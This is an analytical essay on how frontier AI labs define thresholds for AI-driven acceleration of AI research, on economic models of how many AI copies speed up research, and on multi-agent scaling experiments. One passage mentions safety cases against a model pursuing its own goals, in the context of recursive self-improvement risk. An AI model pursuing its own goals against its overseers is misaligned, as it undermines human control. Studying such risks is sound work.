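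OpenAI may soon change these terms. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework by August 2026. OpenAI was still using it on 1 September, when *Path to Astra* announced the company's first Critical designation, for cybersecurity rather than self-improvement. OpenAI responded by strengthening Astra's safeguards for release, so a Critical designation doesn't necessarily keep a model from the public.

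### Google DeepMind's levels

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has one level for accelerating machine-learning research and another for automating it. In the September 2025 version, a model reaches the acceleration level when its use in AI development has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches the automation level when it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same total cost.

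The original framework, from May 2024, gave a threefold increase in the pace of algorithmic progress as an example of significant acceleration. Google DeepMind dropped this figure in the February 2025 revision. Without a number, a technicality can't decide whether a model has reached the threshold, but outsiders can't easily tell when the company ought to act. When a model reaches one of these levels, Google DeepMind calls for tighter security around the model's weights. It also reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, before releasing the model or using it on a large scale inside the company.

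| Threshold | Speedup | Baseline | Does growth in compute count? | How long must it last? | What must happen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, dramatic acceleration | 2 times | The higher of the expected rate and the fastest extended rate, both without significant AI help | Not by itself; AI must plausibly account for a substantial part | No set time, and an expected doubling is enough | Security, logging and alignment work, with external review |
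| OpenAI, Critical (lagging indicator) | 5 times | 2024 | Not stated, but AI must cause the improvement | Several months | A halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration level | "Substantially" faster | Historical rates, with no dates | Not stated, but use of the model must cause the speedup | Not stated | Tighter security and a safety case |
| METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, 3X acceleration | 3 times | 2018–2024 | Yes | Two years | Nothing, because it was a survey question |

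### A lab that gets more chips and better AI

Suppose a lab normally triples both its compute and its algorithmic efficiency each year, as in Anthropic's example. This year, a new data centre adds a further tripling of compute, so compute grows ninefold. AI agents also double the pace of algorithmic progress, so efficiency improves ninefold instead of threefold. Effective compute grows 81-fold, as much as it normally would in two years.

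The lab has not met OpenAI's lagging indicator, which requires a generation of models to take four weeks. It now takes the lab ten weeks, down from 20. The lab also isn't on course for a 3X acceleration, which would take 729-fold growth a year for two years. Whether it has reached Google DeepMind's level depends on whether doubling the pace counts as "substantial" and how much of the speedup came from AI.

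Under Anthropic's policy, the answer depends on where the doubling came from. The table shows three ways to reach the same 81-fold growth.

| What changed this year | Compute | Algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute | Has AI caused a doubling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3-fold | 3-fold | 9-fold | No |
| Many more chips | 27-fold | 3-fold | 81-fold | No |
| More chips and AI help | 9-fold | 9-fold | 81-fold | Arguable |
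| AI help alone | 3-fold | 27-fold | 81-fold | Yes |

When chips and AI both contribute, each accounts for half of the extra growth. Either one alone would have produced 27-fold growth, or one and a half times the normal pace. Anthropic's policy requires only that AI plausibly account for a "substantial" part of the doubling, and half could qualify. But the lab can't build a new data centre every year, so someone could reasonably argue that the trend won't lead to further acceleration.

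In practice, the two causes are harder to separate, because the new chips also let researchers run more experiments. Some of the improvement in algorithms may therefore be due to the data centre. To work out AI's share, the lab has to estimate what its researchers would have discovered with the same chips and no AI, which it can't observe directly.

Conversely, if chips alone raised growth to 729-fold a year for two years, the lab would pass the 3X test without meeting Anthropic's condition that AI be a cause.

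In the last row, a doubling requires algorithms to improve three times as fast as usual, because compute grows no faster than before. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) makes a similar calculation and gets 2.5 to 3 times, which Cotra widens to two to three to allow for uncertainty about AI's share. Since researchers also need compute to test their ideas, she estimates that their labour would have to speed up by roughly the square of that, or four to nine times. A lab whose staff had become only twice as productive would therefore be well short of Anthropic's threshold.

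### Knowing only afterwards

A lab can't confirm that its rate of progress has doubled until it has advanced at the faster rate for long enough to measure it. By the time new models score higher than the old trend predicted, the research behind them is finished, and the lab may already be using those models to build the next ones. Anthropic warned investors of this delay in the prospectus it filed in October 2026. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the company added a week later that it had failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.

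The delay matters more when the required speedup is larger. The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that about three years of progress could accumulate before OpenAI's lagging indicator detected the problem. That figure is right if "several months" means about seven, since seven months at five times the old rate would produce 35 months of progress. The essay also objects that OpenAI hasn't defined a generational improvement precisely enough to measure, and that self-improvement was the only tracked category in GPT-5.5's safety documentation with no external evaluators.

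The three-year figure applies only to the lagging indicator. OpenAI could declare a model Critical as soon as it had an agent better than human research scientists, without waiting for any speedup, and its High level is meant to bring in safeguards even earlier. Google DeepMind periodically runs early-warning evaluations, each with an alert threshold low enough that the company should have time to prepare before a model reaches the level of concern.

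Anthropic's 2025 policy also included a lower threshold. If a model could fully automate entry-level research work, the company had to make a case that it had dealt with the risks of the model pursuing its own goals. By February 2026, Anthropic found it increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that its models had reached this threshold, and said that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. Its current policy says only that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible.

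Anthropic now relies on the word "expect", which lets it declare a doubling from forecasts before its models show one. It did so on 10 November 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls Anthropic's threshold an "early warning threshold". The name makes sense if a doubling begins a much larger acceleration, but a lab that waited to observe the doubling would get the warning late.

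Forecasts solve the timing problem but make the decision harder to check. Zinner points out that Anthropic's filing didn't specify which future models the company had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Publishing more leading indicators would help, as METR recommended after reviewing Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. In that report, Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was very low, but didn't consider that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

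The essay on OpenAI's red line proposes the simpler rule of halting when an independent body finds that a model's time horizon has passed two months at a 50% success rate. Evaluators could apply this rule before a lab put thousands of copies to work, but it goes back to judging the group by one agent's score. In the 2025 survey, even forecasters who assumed that AI could outdo people on month-long research projects gave a 3X acceleration only about a one-in-five chance. If they were right, a halt based on that kind of skill would usually come when no such acceleration was on the way. Whether that is too cautious depends on how much worse it would be to stop too late than to stop unnecessarily.

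## Models of how research output grows with the number of copies

To predict faster progress, a lab needs a formula based on how many copies it can run, how fast they work and how many chips are left for experiments. Nearly all such formulas imply that 900 copies will do far less than 900 times as much research as one. They differ on how much less, and on whether progress eventually reaches a limit that adding copies cannot raise.

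### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the overall speedup when only part of a job gets faster. If that part originally took a fraction p of the time and now goes s times as fast, then:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 50 spent on coding and 50 on waiting for experiments, studying the results and deciding what to try next. If AI makes the coding 100 times as fast, the coding takes half a day and the whole project takes 50.5 days, so the project goes about twice as fast. Making the coding a million times as fast would save less than another half day.

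The larger the speedup you hope for, the more it matters if AI gives little help with even a small part of the work. Steve Newman, in the essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* and the discussion below it, supposed that AI research consists of 200 activities, each making up at least 0.1% of the work, and that AI is vastly better than people at 150 of them, moderately better at 40, and little help with the last ten. Those ten are at least 1% of the work, so research can go at most 100 times as fast.

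Amdahl's law assumes that researchers still have to do all of the slow part of their work. Often they can avoid some of it, for example by writing extra code that lets them test an idea on a smaller model. The law also takes the speedup s as given, so it can't be used to predict how much faster coding would go with another thousand coders.

### The parallel penalty

Economists who study research have a term for what goes wrong when more people work at once: they step on each other's toes. Two teams make the same discovery, or one spends a month on an idea that another has already ruled out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model of AI research, represents this with an exponent, λ (lambda). When λ is below 1, doubling the research effort less than doubles the rate of progress. For N identical workers, a simple version is:

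effective labour = speed × N^λ

One worker at normal speed provides one unit. A hundred workers provide 100 units if λ is 1, ten if it is 0.5, and one if it is 0. The exponent λ doesn't apply to speed, because a worker who becomes twice as fast doesn't gain a colleague whose work they might duplicate or have to wait for. When λ is below 1, multiplying speed therefore increases output more than multiplying headcount by the same factor.

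The exponent comes from the economics of ideas, where researchers produce discoveries much as factories produce goods. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply the standard equation to AI algorithms:

rate of improvement = constant × (current quality of algorithms)^φ × (research effort)^λ

λ describes the effect of many people working at the same time, while φ (phi) describes the effect of what earlier researchers found. If φ is below 1, each further percentage improvement takes more effort than the last. In the argument about composers since Mozart, blaming poor organisation implies that λ is low, while blaming a lack of easy discoveries is a claim about φ.

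Whitfill and Wu apply λ to labour and computing power together, while the AI Futures Project applies a penalty only to coding labour, with λ at about 0.5. Other forecasters have used values of λ from about 0.4 to 0.7.

### Greenblatt's rule

Effective labour doesn't translate directly into progress, because researchers also need chips for their experiments. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research uses this rule of thumb:

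pace of AI research = labour^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

Labour and experiment compute are both expressed as multiples of their starting levels. Their exponents add up to 1, so ten times the labour with ten times the compute gives ten times the pace. Ten times the labour with the same compute gives 10^0.55, or about 3.5, times the pace. "Labour" means how many times faster the whole staff works, so anyone using the rule for a larger number of workers has to apply the parallel penalty first.

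The rule gives only the pace of algorithmic research at one moment and leaves out φ, the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the other third to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect. On these figures, if staff work four times as fast, algorithmic research speeds up 2.15-fold, but AI progress as a whole speeds up only 1.75-fold. Doubling the pace of overall progress would require staff to work about 5.3 times as fast. Greenblatt believes the AI Futures Project's model, which has a similar structure but different constants, would require them to work about eight times as fast.

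The essay *My picture of the present in AI* applies the same reasoning to a more modest case, estimating that AI had made engineering at a leading lab 1.6 times as fast but AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Most of the gain is lost because engineering is only part of research labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms are only one source of progress.

Extra compute speeds up research even if nobody works any faster. Kwa calculates from Greenblatt's rule that tripling compute, which labs now do each year, makes research about 1.6 times as fast.

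### 900 slow copies or 30 fast ones

Suppose a lab can replace one researcher with either 900 copies working at human speed or 30 copies working at 30 times human speed. The experiment compute stays the same, and λ is 0.5. Both groups do 900 hours of human-speed work in an hour, but they speed up research by very different amounts:

- **900 copies at human speed.** Effective labour is 900^0.5 = 30 units, and the pace of research is 30^0.55, or about 6.5 times what it was.
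- **30 copies at 30 times human speed.** Effective labour is 30 × 30^0.5, or about 164 units, and the pace is 164^0.55, or about 16.5 times what it was.

If training runs kept growing at their usual rate, these would correspond to overall AI progress about 4.7 and 11.3 times as fast under Greenblatt's weights.

The result for the fast copies is less reliable. Greenblatt offers the rule for increases of less than about 30-fold in either input, and 164 units of labour is well outside that range. Both results are also sensitive to λ:

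| λ | Pace with 900 copies at human speed | Pace with 30 copies at 30 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4.5 times | 13.7 times |
| 0.5 | 6.5 times | 16.5 times |
| 0.7 | 13.7 times | 24 times |
| 1 | 42 times | 42 times |

The exponents in the rule matter at least as much. Greenblatt considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour. With λ back at 0.5, a labour exponent of 0.3 gives 2.8 times for the slow copies and 4.6 times for the fast ones, while 0.7 gives 11 times and 36 times.

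The fast copies always do at least as well in this comparison because it ignores how much computing capacity the copies use. When capacity is limited, a lab needs some idea of λ to decide how fast to run its agents. On AI 2027's imagined chips, 1,000 copies running 30 times as fast use as much capacity as 440,000 slow ones. The fast copies would provide about 43% more effective labour at λ = 0.5, but the slow copies would provide more if λ were above about 0.56. In SemiAnalysis' measurements, a roughly tenfold increase in speed reduced the number of copies that could run to about 1/300. At that ratio, the slow copies would provide more effective labour even at λ = 0.5.

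A lab also has to decide how to divide its chips between agents and experiments. Under the same assumptions, doubling the copies' speed raises the pace of research by 46%, doubling experiment compute raises it by 37%, and doubling the number of copies raises it by only 21%. If a lab divides a fixed stock of chips between ordinary-speed agents and experiments, research goes fastest when the agents get about 38%. The exact split matters little, since giving them only 15% would slow research by about a tenth. These percentages are only as reliable as the exponents used to calculate them. A fuller model would also let the best split change as the AI improved, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves to future research.

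### Why AI 2027 gives its coder only a fivefold speedup

AI 2027's definition of a superhuman coder also requires 30 copies for each human engineer, running at 30 times human speed. If those copies could do every part of research, the calculation above would give a speedup of about 16.5. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a much lower multiplier of 5 because people still choose the experiments.

Five is nevertheless more than Amdahl's law allows if coding takes half of a researcher's time. Even with coding 100 times as fast, coding would have to take up about 81% of the original work to produce a fivefold speedup. Kokotajlo and Lifland got a higher number by asking how a lab could use nearly unlimited coding labour to get more from its chips:

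| What the lab could do | Estimated effect on the pace of research |
|---|---|
| Concentrate its chips on the most promising project | 1.5 to 3 times |
| Run smaller experiments where possible | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Find bugs before a run and stop failed runs early | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Test more variables in each experiment | 1.1 to 1.5 times |
| Suffer from blind spots that all the copies share | 0.8 to 1 times |

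The largest effect comes from reducing the time that chips are held up by people's work. Suppose a company's best team has 20% of the chips. Giving the team all the chips today might make it only about 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would sit idle or run something unimportant while the team wrote the next experiment. If writing the experiment took almost no time, the team could go nearly five times as fast.

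The estimates multiply to about 5.8, with a 90% interval from 3.4 to 10, and the forecasters settled on 5. There's good reason to distrust this method, because when Kokotajlo and Lifland extended it to an AI that could do all of research, the product was 417, which they rejected as too high in favour of 25. But their list leaves out any help the coder might give with choosing experiments, and including it would raise the estimate.

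One of the estimates behind the 25 comes from a survey about almost the same problem as the comparison above. In March 2024, researchers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine 30 AI copies of each person at their company, all working 30 times as fast, while compute kept growing at its recent rate. Their estimates of overall AI progress ranged from about 1.5 to 20 times the current pace and averaged about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland double this average to get 10 as their estimate of the effect on algorithms alone.

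They also estimated the speedup in steps. Making everyone 30 times as fast gives a speedup of 7, and having 30 times as many workers triples that to 21. Greenblatt's rule, at 16.5, falls between the two. The agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because all three numbers come from intuitions about a situation nobody has experienced. The survey respondents' separate estimates for particular benefits, such as better debugging, multiplied to about 14, nearly three times their direct answers, so people evidently find it hard to estimate a large speedup consistently.

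In December 2025, the AI Futures Project reduced the speedups it expected from partial automation. This was a large part of why it pushed its forecast for fully automated coding back three to five years, though it has since moved its forecasts earlier again. In the revised model, improvements in coding matter less and less because the lab runs short of compute for experiments. Progress then depends mainly on research taste, which lets the lab learn more from each experiment.

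### Did AI 2027 bet against Amdahl's law?

In AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland also assigned speedups larger than 5, with 25 for an AI that matches the best human researchers, 250 for one that is vastly better at research, and 2,000 for one that is vastly better at everything. Newman objected that speedups this large would require AI to accelerate almost every detail of the work. For a 2,000-fold speedup, the activities that AI can't help with must take up less than 0.05% of the original time. Newman doubted that a lab could speed up that much of the work, because AI research includes cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and many other jobs, some of which will be harder to automate than others.

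Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated the objection. They argued that an AI that chose much better experiments could more than double the pace of research, even if running experiments took half of researchers' time and AI did nothing to speed them up. The lab would need fewer experiments to get the same result. Newman replied that this treats progress as the product of two factors, speed and judgement, whereas real research involves many different activities and good judgement can't compensate for delays in all of them.

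Greenblatt replied that, by definition, an AI that qualifies for the 25-fold speedup is at least as good as the best human researchers overall and runs 30 times as fast. In Newman's example, it would therefore do even the ten stubborn activities 30 times as fast, which raises the limit from 100 to 3,000. Pure mathematics is a clearer example because it needs hardly any equipment. If a billion copies of each of the world's 1,000 best mathematicians ran at 1,000 times normal speed, Greenblatt would expect mathematics to advance more than 1,000 times as fast, however many activities it involves.

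Newman accepted much of this in *Updates from comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. He acknowledged that he had misunderstood what AI 2027 meant by a superhuman AI researcher, but he still found the very high speedups hard to believe.

Greenblatt is right about an AI that can do everything. For a lab without such an AI, Newman's objection still holds, because running more copies, or running them faster, doesn't help with a task they do badly. The objection is also relevant to how long it would take to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher, which Greenblatt thought was the real disagreement.

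Experiments, unlike mathematics, need chips. Greenblatt suggested that the best employees at an AI company may be ten times as good at using compute as the median employee, and that AI could extend this advantage well beyond the human range. If so, a lab could keep speeding up with the chips it has; otherwise, its supply of chips will limit the speedup even when AI can do all the work.

### Can more copies make up for too few chips?

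*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists four things that could hold back AI research: human labour, experiment compute, inference compute and training compute. Running more copies makes up for missing labour only on tasks that AI can do, and it doesn't add chips for experiments. The gain in research output from more copies therefore depends on how well a lab can replace experiments with reasoning.

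Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of chips and labs respond by using 2% more chips per researcher, the elasticity is 2. When the elasticity is high, the inputs replace each other easily, as tea and coffee do. When it is zero, they can't replace each other at all. For example, a taxi company with 100 cars and 100 drivers on shift gains nothing from another driver.

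The crucial value is 1, which Greenblatt's rule assumes. At 1 or above, adding labour can speed up research without limit. Below 1, fixed compute eventually limits the pace of research, no matter how many copies the lab runs or how clever they are. The table shows how much faster research would go if labour increased while compute stayed the same, assuming that an extra 1% of either is equally useful at the start.

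| Increase in effective labour | Elasticity 0.7 | Elasticity 0.83 | Elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 times | 2.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 times | 3.7 times | 6 times | 10 times |
| 1,000 times | 4.5 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| Unlimited | 5 times | 32 times | No limit |

The three columns are so close at ten times the labour that measurements from a lab with modest AI help could hardly distinguish them, but they differ sevenfold at a thousand times. In the earlier comparison, an elasticity of 0.7 would give the 900 slow copies a speedup of about 3.1 and the 30 fast ones about 3.9, so the choice between speed and numbers would matter much less.

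Epoch AI used the figure of 0.7 to argue that a shortage of compute could soon halt an acceleration driven by software alone. The figure comes from a 2014 study by Oberfield and Raval of labour and capital in American manufacturing. Epoch AI used it as an example of how inputs combine elsewhere in the economy because nobody had a good estimate for AI research. But a factory's machines and workers may not have much in common with a lab's chips and researchers.

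Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity using data from AI labs. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, a period when chips became much cheaper relative to researchers. They looked at how research compute per employee changed with relative prices. The estimated elasticity was 2.58, which would mean labour can easily replace compute.

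They got the opposite answer when they counted experiments instead of computing power. As a lab's best models grow, it needs larger experiments to learn anything about them. If its main training run becomes ten times as big, the lab needs ten times the research compute to run the same number of experiments near that size. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that adding researchers without adding experiments is like adding taxi drivers without adding taxis, and does not increase output.

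The two estimates differ because a unit of computing power became far cheaper over the decade, while the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which estimate is right, and the data aren't sufficient to tell. They had no figures for most labs' research compute, so they assumed that every lab in every year spent a third as much on it as on training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be "badly wrong" if the ratio changed.

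Whitfill and Wu show that if the elasticity is below 1, software improvements can accelerate without limit on fixed hardware only if φ is above 1. In that case, a fixed staff of human researchers could produce the same kind of acceleration without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. If the elasticity is above 1, such acceleration requires only that φ and λ add up to more than 1, which they consider possible.

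Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, thinks the economic estimates overstate how tightly compute limits research output, because they come from settings where inputs changed by modest amounts. Automated research could increase labour by a factor of thousands or more. He prefers an elasticity of about 0.83 to 1, and expects the choice within that range to make little difference until labour has grown enormously. It may matter sooner, since the results in the table for the two ends of the range already differ threefold at 1,000 times the labour. Even so, Davidson put the chance of software alone raising effective compute by a factor of at least 100,000 within a year at only 10–40%.

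Past trends give Davidson's view some support. Since 2012, compute for AI experiments has grown roughly 100 million-fold, while the number of researchers has grown perhaps a thousand- to ten-thousand-fold. Labs are spending a growing share of their money on chips. If the elasticity were low, that share should be shrinking, because labour would by now be so scarce relative to compute that extra chips would be nearly useless.

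This argument works less well against the version that counts experiments. Training runs have grown so much that a lab today may be able to run no more near-frontier experiments than it could a decade ago, so these experiments may never have become plentiful. Davidson replies that training runs have also grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips. If near-frontier experiments were the limit, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past decade, and it hasn't. But individual labs might have avoided a slowdown by greatly increasing their spending, which wouldn't help a lab with a fixed supply of chips.

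A lab with OpenAI's chips but a staff who thought a tenth as fast as OpenAI's would probably make much slower progress. If going from a tenth of human speed to human speed helps so much, it would be a strange coincidence if going to ten times human speed hardly helped, as a low ceiling implies. A believer in the ceiling could reply that the slow staff would leave most of their chips idle, while real researchers already complain that they don't have enough. If so, the coincidence could be explained simply by labs having hired people until chips became scarce.

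*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models an extreme version of the bottleneck view, in which experiment compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. Extra copies therefore add nothing, and halving the growth of compute halves the growth of AI's time horizon. The past trend is consistent with this model, but labs have increased their staff and chips together, so the trend can't show which was responsible. The paper tests the model by comparing larger and smaller versions of Llama and Qwen models. This comparison shows how performance depends on training compute, but not whether more labour would have produced better algorithms.

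Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* instead treats the shortage of chips as a limit on how fast AI progress is at the start. It estimates how much progress would speed up when AI took over all of a lab's research, partly from surveys that asked AI researchers how much compute would hold them back. In the model, progress also slows as software approaches the most efficient possible use of its hardware.

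### Are human teams a guide to identical copies?

The exponents in Greenblatt's rule are his own judgement, and the surveys that could test them are small. Kokotajlo and Lifland cite a poll of six AI safety researchers, whose median answer was that they would work at 60% of their current pace with a tenth of the compute. This implies an exponent of about 0.22 on compute, half of Greenblatt's. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the 60% to 40% because people at leading labs probably depend more on compute, which raises the implied exponent to 0.4.

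The same six people thought that ten times as much compute would make them only 1.18 times as fast. If the elasticity were 1, a group that slows to 60% of its speed with a tenth of the compute should become about 1.67 times as fast with ten times as much. Their answers fit an elasticity below 1 better, although six people's guesses are weak evidence.

The evidence for λ comes from research done by humans. Forethought, for example, cites economists' work on how research effort produces ideas, along with a statistical review of studies of the stepping-on-toes effect, in its model. Such studies typically compare research staff or spending with results over years, across whole firms, industries or countries, which is rather different from one lab starting 900 agents at once.

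Some causes of the human penalty wouldn't apply to copies. A growing field may have to hire less talented people, but the 900th copy of a model is as good as the first. This and the copies' easier coordination suggest that λ is higher for copies than for human teams.

The copies' shared biases, by contrast, slow research. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that once AI did all the work, the lack of diversity would reduce the pace of research to between 28% and 95% of what it would otherwise be. For coders they expected a loss of no more than 20%, presumably because tests can show whether a program works, while a bad research idea can look good for months.

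λ may not be a fixed number at all. Trammell, writing for Epoch AI, argues that research also requires "parallelization technology", meaning ways to divide work, coordinate it and put the results together. Whichever is scarcer, that technology or the raw supply of labour and equipment, limits how much research gets done. With an exponent, the millionth copy always adds a little. In Trammell's account, copies beyond what the lab can coordinate add nothing until somebody finds a better way to organise them. Anthropic's agent teams, in which software coordinates many agents on one project, are his example of such an improvement.

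Uncertainty about how much copies speed up research is large enough to change what a lab should expect. Under Greenblatt's rule, 900 copies at human speed would make research about 14 times as fast if λ is 0.7 and the copies' shared blind spots don't reduce the pace, but only about 2.2 times as fast if λ is 0.4 and those blind spots halve it.

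## Controlled experiments that add agents to a task

Most evidence for the parallel penalty comes from studies of human researchers, but anyone with access to a model can test groups of copies directly. These experiments usually hold a task fixed, vary the number of agents or the way they communicate, and compare the results.

Adding agents to a task tests different things depending on whether the larger group also gets more computing power. If ten agents share one agent's computing budget, the experiment tests whether dividing the work helps. If each agent gets a full budget, it tests whether adding both agents and computing power helps, and a group could easily pass this test but fail the first.

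### Groups on one agent's budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with small groups on a fixed budget. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest being GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and gave every arrangement the same prompts and tools. Each attempt used an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens, however many agents shared them. There were five arrangements:

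- **Single agent.** One agent does everything.
- **Independent.** Three agents work separately, and the system joins their answers together without comparing them.
- **Centralised.** An orchestrator divides the work among three agents and checks what they send back, for up to five rounds.
- **Decentralised.** Three agents debate with each other for three rounds.
- **Hybrid.** An orchestrator directs the agents, which can also message each other.

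Across six benchmarks, this made 260 combinations, with one model missing from the last two because Anthropic had retired it. The table shows the single agent's average success rate and the relative change for the best and worst kinds of group.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (an entry-level analyst's questions) | 34.9% | Centralised, +81% | Independent, +57% |
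| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts across many web pages) | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9% | Independent, −35% |
| Workbench (office tasks such as email and calendars) | 62.9% | Decentralised, +6% | Independent, −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | Independent, +2% | Centralised, −19% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software) | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2% | Independent, −15% |
| PlanCraft (making items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39% | Independent, −70% |

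On average, groups did 0.3% worse than single agents, but the results differed greatly between tasks. A question about a company merger can be split among agents, with one reading the news, another reading the official filings and a third working out the effect on operations. In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the ingredients and made the item. A centralised group assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory. Only the third agent's work was necessary, because the recipe took a moment to find and every agent could already see the inventory.

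Coordination also left fewer tokens for reasoning in each turn. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, a centralised group 27.7 and a hybrid group 44.3, so 4,800 tokens allow about 670 per turn for the single agent and 110 for the hybrid group.

### When one agent is already good enough

Kim and colleagues found that groups of agents were unlikely to help once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This is partly because an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks leaves a group only ten percentage points to gain. The rule correctly predicted whether groups would help in 94% of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. In the table, however, debate helped slightly on Workbench, where single agents were well above the threshold, and an orchestrator hurt performance on Terminal-Bench, where they were below it.

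The statistical evidence for the threshold is weaker than the 94% figure suggests. The regression includes a term for extra agents becoming less useful as single-agent success rises. This term is significant if all 260 combinations count as separate evidence (p = 0.004), but not after correcting for the similarity of results from the same benchmark (p = 0.105). Single-agent success remains significant by itself, but that only shows that tasks that are easy for one agent are usually easier for groups too. In the 2026 journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim and colleagues call the threshold a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle.

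*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) tested the rule on tasks where agents deal with a user. Extra agents lowered scores. The size of the loss didn't detectably depend on how good the single agent was, but 12 data points were too few to rule out a substantial relationship.

Three newer models scored higher on BrowseComp-Plus when they worked in groups. The best arrangement raised Gemini 3.0 Pro from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34% to 48%, while GPT-5.2 rose only from 45% to 48%. This fits the threshold, but the regression also predicted that the hybrid arrangement would be best for all three models, and it wasn't best for any of them.

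### Errors with and without a checker

In the independent arrangement, nobody compares the agents' answers, so one agent's mistake goes into the final result. An orchestrator might catch it. Kim and colleagues report "error amplification" relative to a single agent, which scores 1. Independent groups score 17.2, decentralised 7.8, hybrid 5.1 and centralised 4.4.

The 17-fold figure for independent groups is an estimate of the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on records of what the agents did. It does not mean that these groups gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Independent groups failed on 63% of tasks on average, compared with 53% for single agents and 54% for centralised groups. Central checking helped, but only enough for groups to do about as well as a single agent.

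Checking worked best against forgotten information. Agents working alone left out something they had already established in 16–25% of cases, compared with 8% for agents under an orchestrator. More communication didn't always help, since misunderstandings and conflicts over who was doing what affected 12.4% of hybrid cases but only 1.8% of centralised ones.

### Chains of identical agents

In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) arranged one to eight agents in a chain. All ran on the same model, but each had a different short description of its personality, beliefs and expertise. Each agent read the whole conversation so far and added a reply. After three rounds, the first agent wrote the final answer.

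Adding agents often raised larger models' accuracy at first and then lowered it. Qwen2.5-72B, an open Chinese model, scored 61% on abstract algebra with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight. Li and colleagues added meaningless text to make every conversation in these runs equally long, so the fall wasn't simply due to bigger groups having more to read. The pattern was similar when the agents debated in a group chat, where Llama 3.1 70B scored 75% with four or five agents and 50% with six. Models with 7 or 8 billion weights only got worse as the chain grew.

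The exact peaks don't mean much. Each group answered the 17 questions in each subject three times, so Qwen's scores represent 31, 37 and 33 correct answers out of 51. Li and colleagues also claim the rise and fall only for models where at least two group sizes did as well as a single agent, which excludes the cases where adding agents only lowered the score.

A single agent reasoning step by step matched or beat the best chain of agents on abstract algebra and did far better on competition mathematics. Long arguments apparently get worse when a different agent has to take over every few sentences.

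### Tokens per agent and the surgical team

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had groups of 1 to 32 agents build eight small web applications, such as an online shop and a library system, and counted the tokens they used. As the groups grew, tokens per agent fell until there were around eight agents and then rose, while the total rose throughout.

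Wu and colleagues call eight the efficient size based on tokens per agent, which is a poor measure of efficiency because it can fall while total token use rises. If one agent builds an application with 400 tokens and eight agents build the same application with 800, tokens per agent fall from 400 to 100 even though the total doubles. Adding an agent that does nothing would lower the average further. Wu and colleagues also didn't report how good the applications were at each group size, so their results can't show whether eight agents are better than one.

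Their remedy comes from *The Mythical Man-Month*, Fred Brooks's book on why adding programmers to a late project makes it later. Brooks proposed organising programmers like a surgical team, with a few specialists around one leader. In the AI version, a coordinator divides the job, passes results between specialists and assembles the final product. If one of 32 agents is the coordinator and the others talk only to it, the number of pairs that can communicate falls from 496 to 31.

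On five applications, the surgical team delivered 84% of the required features, compared with 51% for MetaGPT, an older system of agents with fixed roles. The team also used four times as many tokens and took nearly six times as long, so some of the improvement may be due to extra computation. The comparison with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is fairer because both used about 7,400 tokens. The surgical team delivered 85.7% of features and Claude Code 82.0%, but the team took about a third longer on average, mostly because of one application. Wu and colleagues did not vary the size of the surgical team, so it is unclear whether this design solves the problem of large groups.

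### When extra agents bring extra compute

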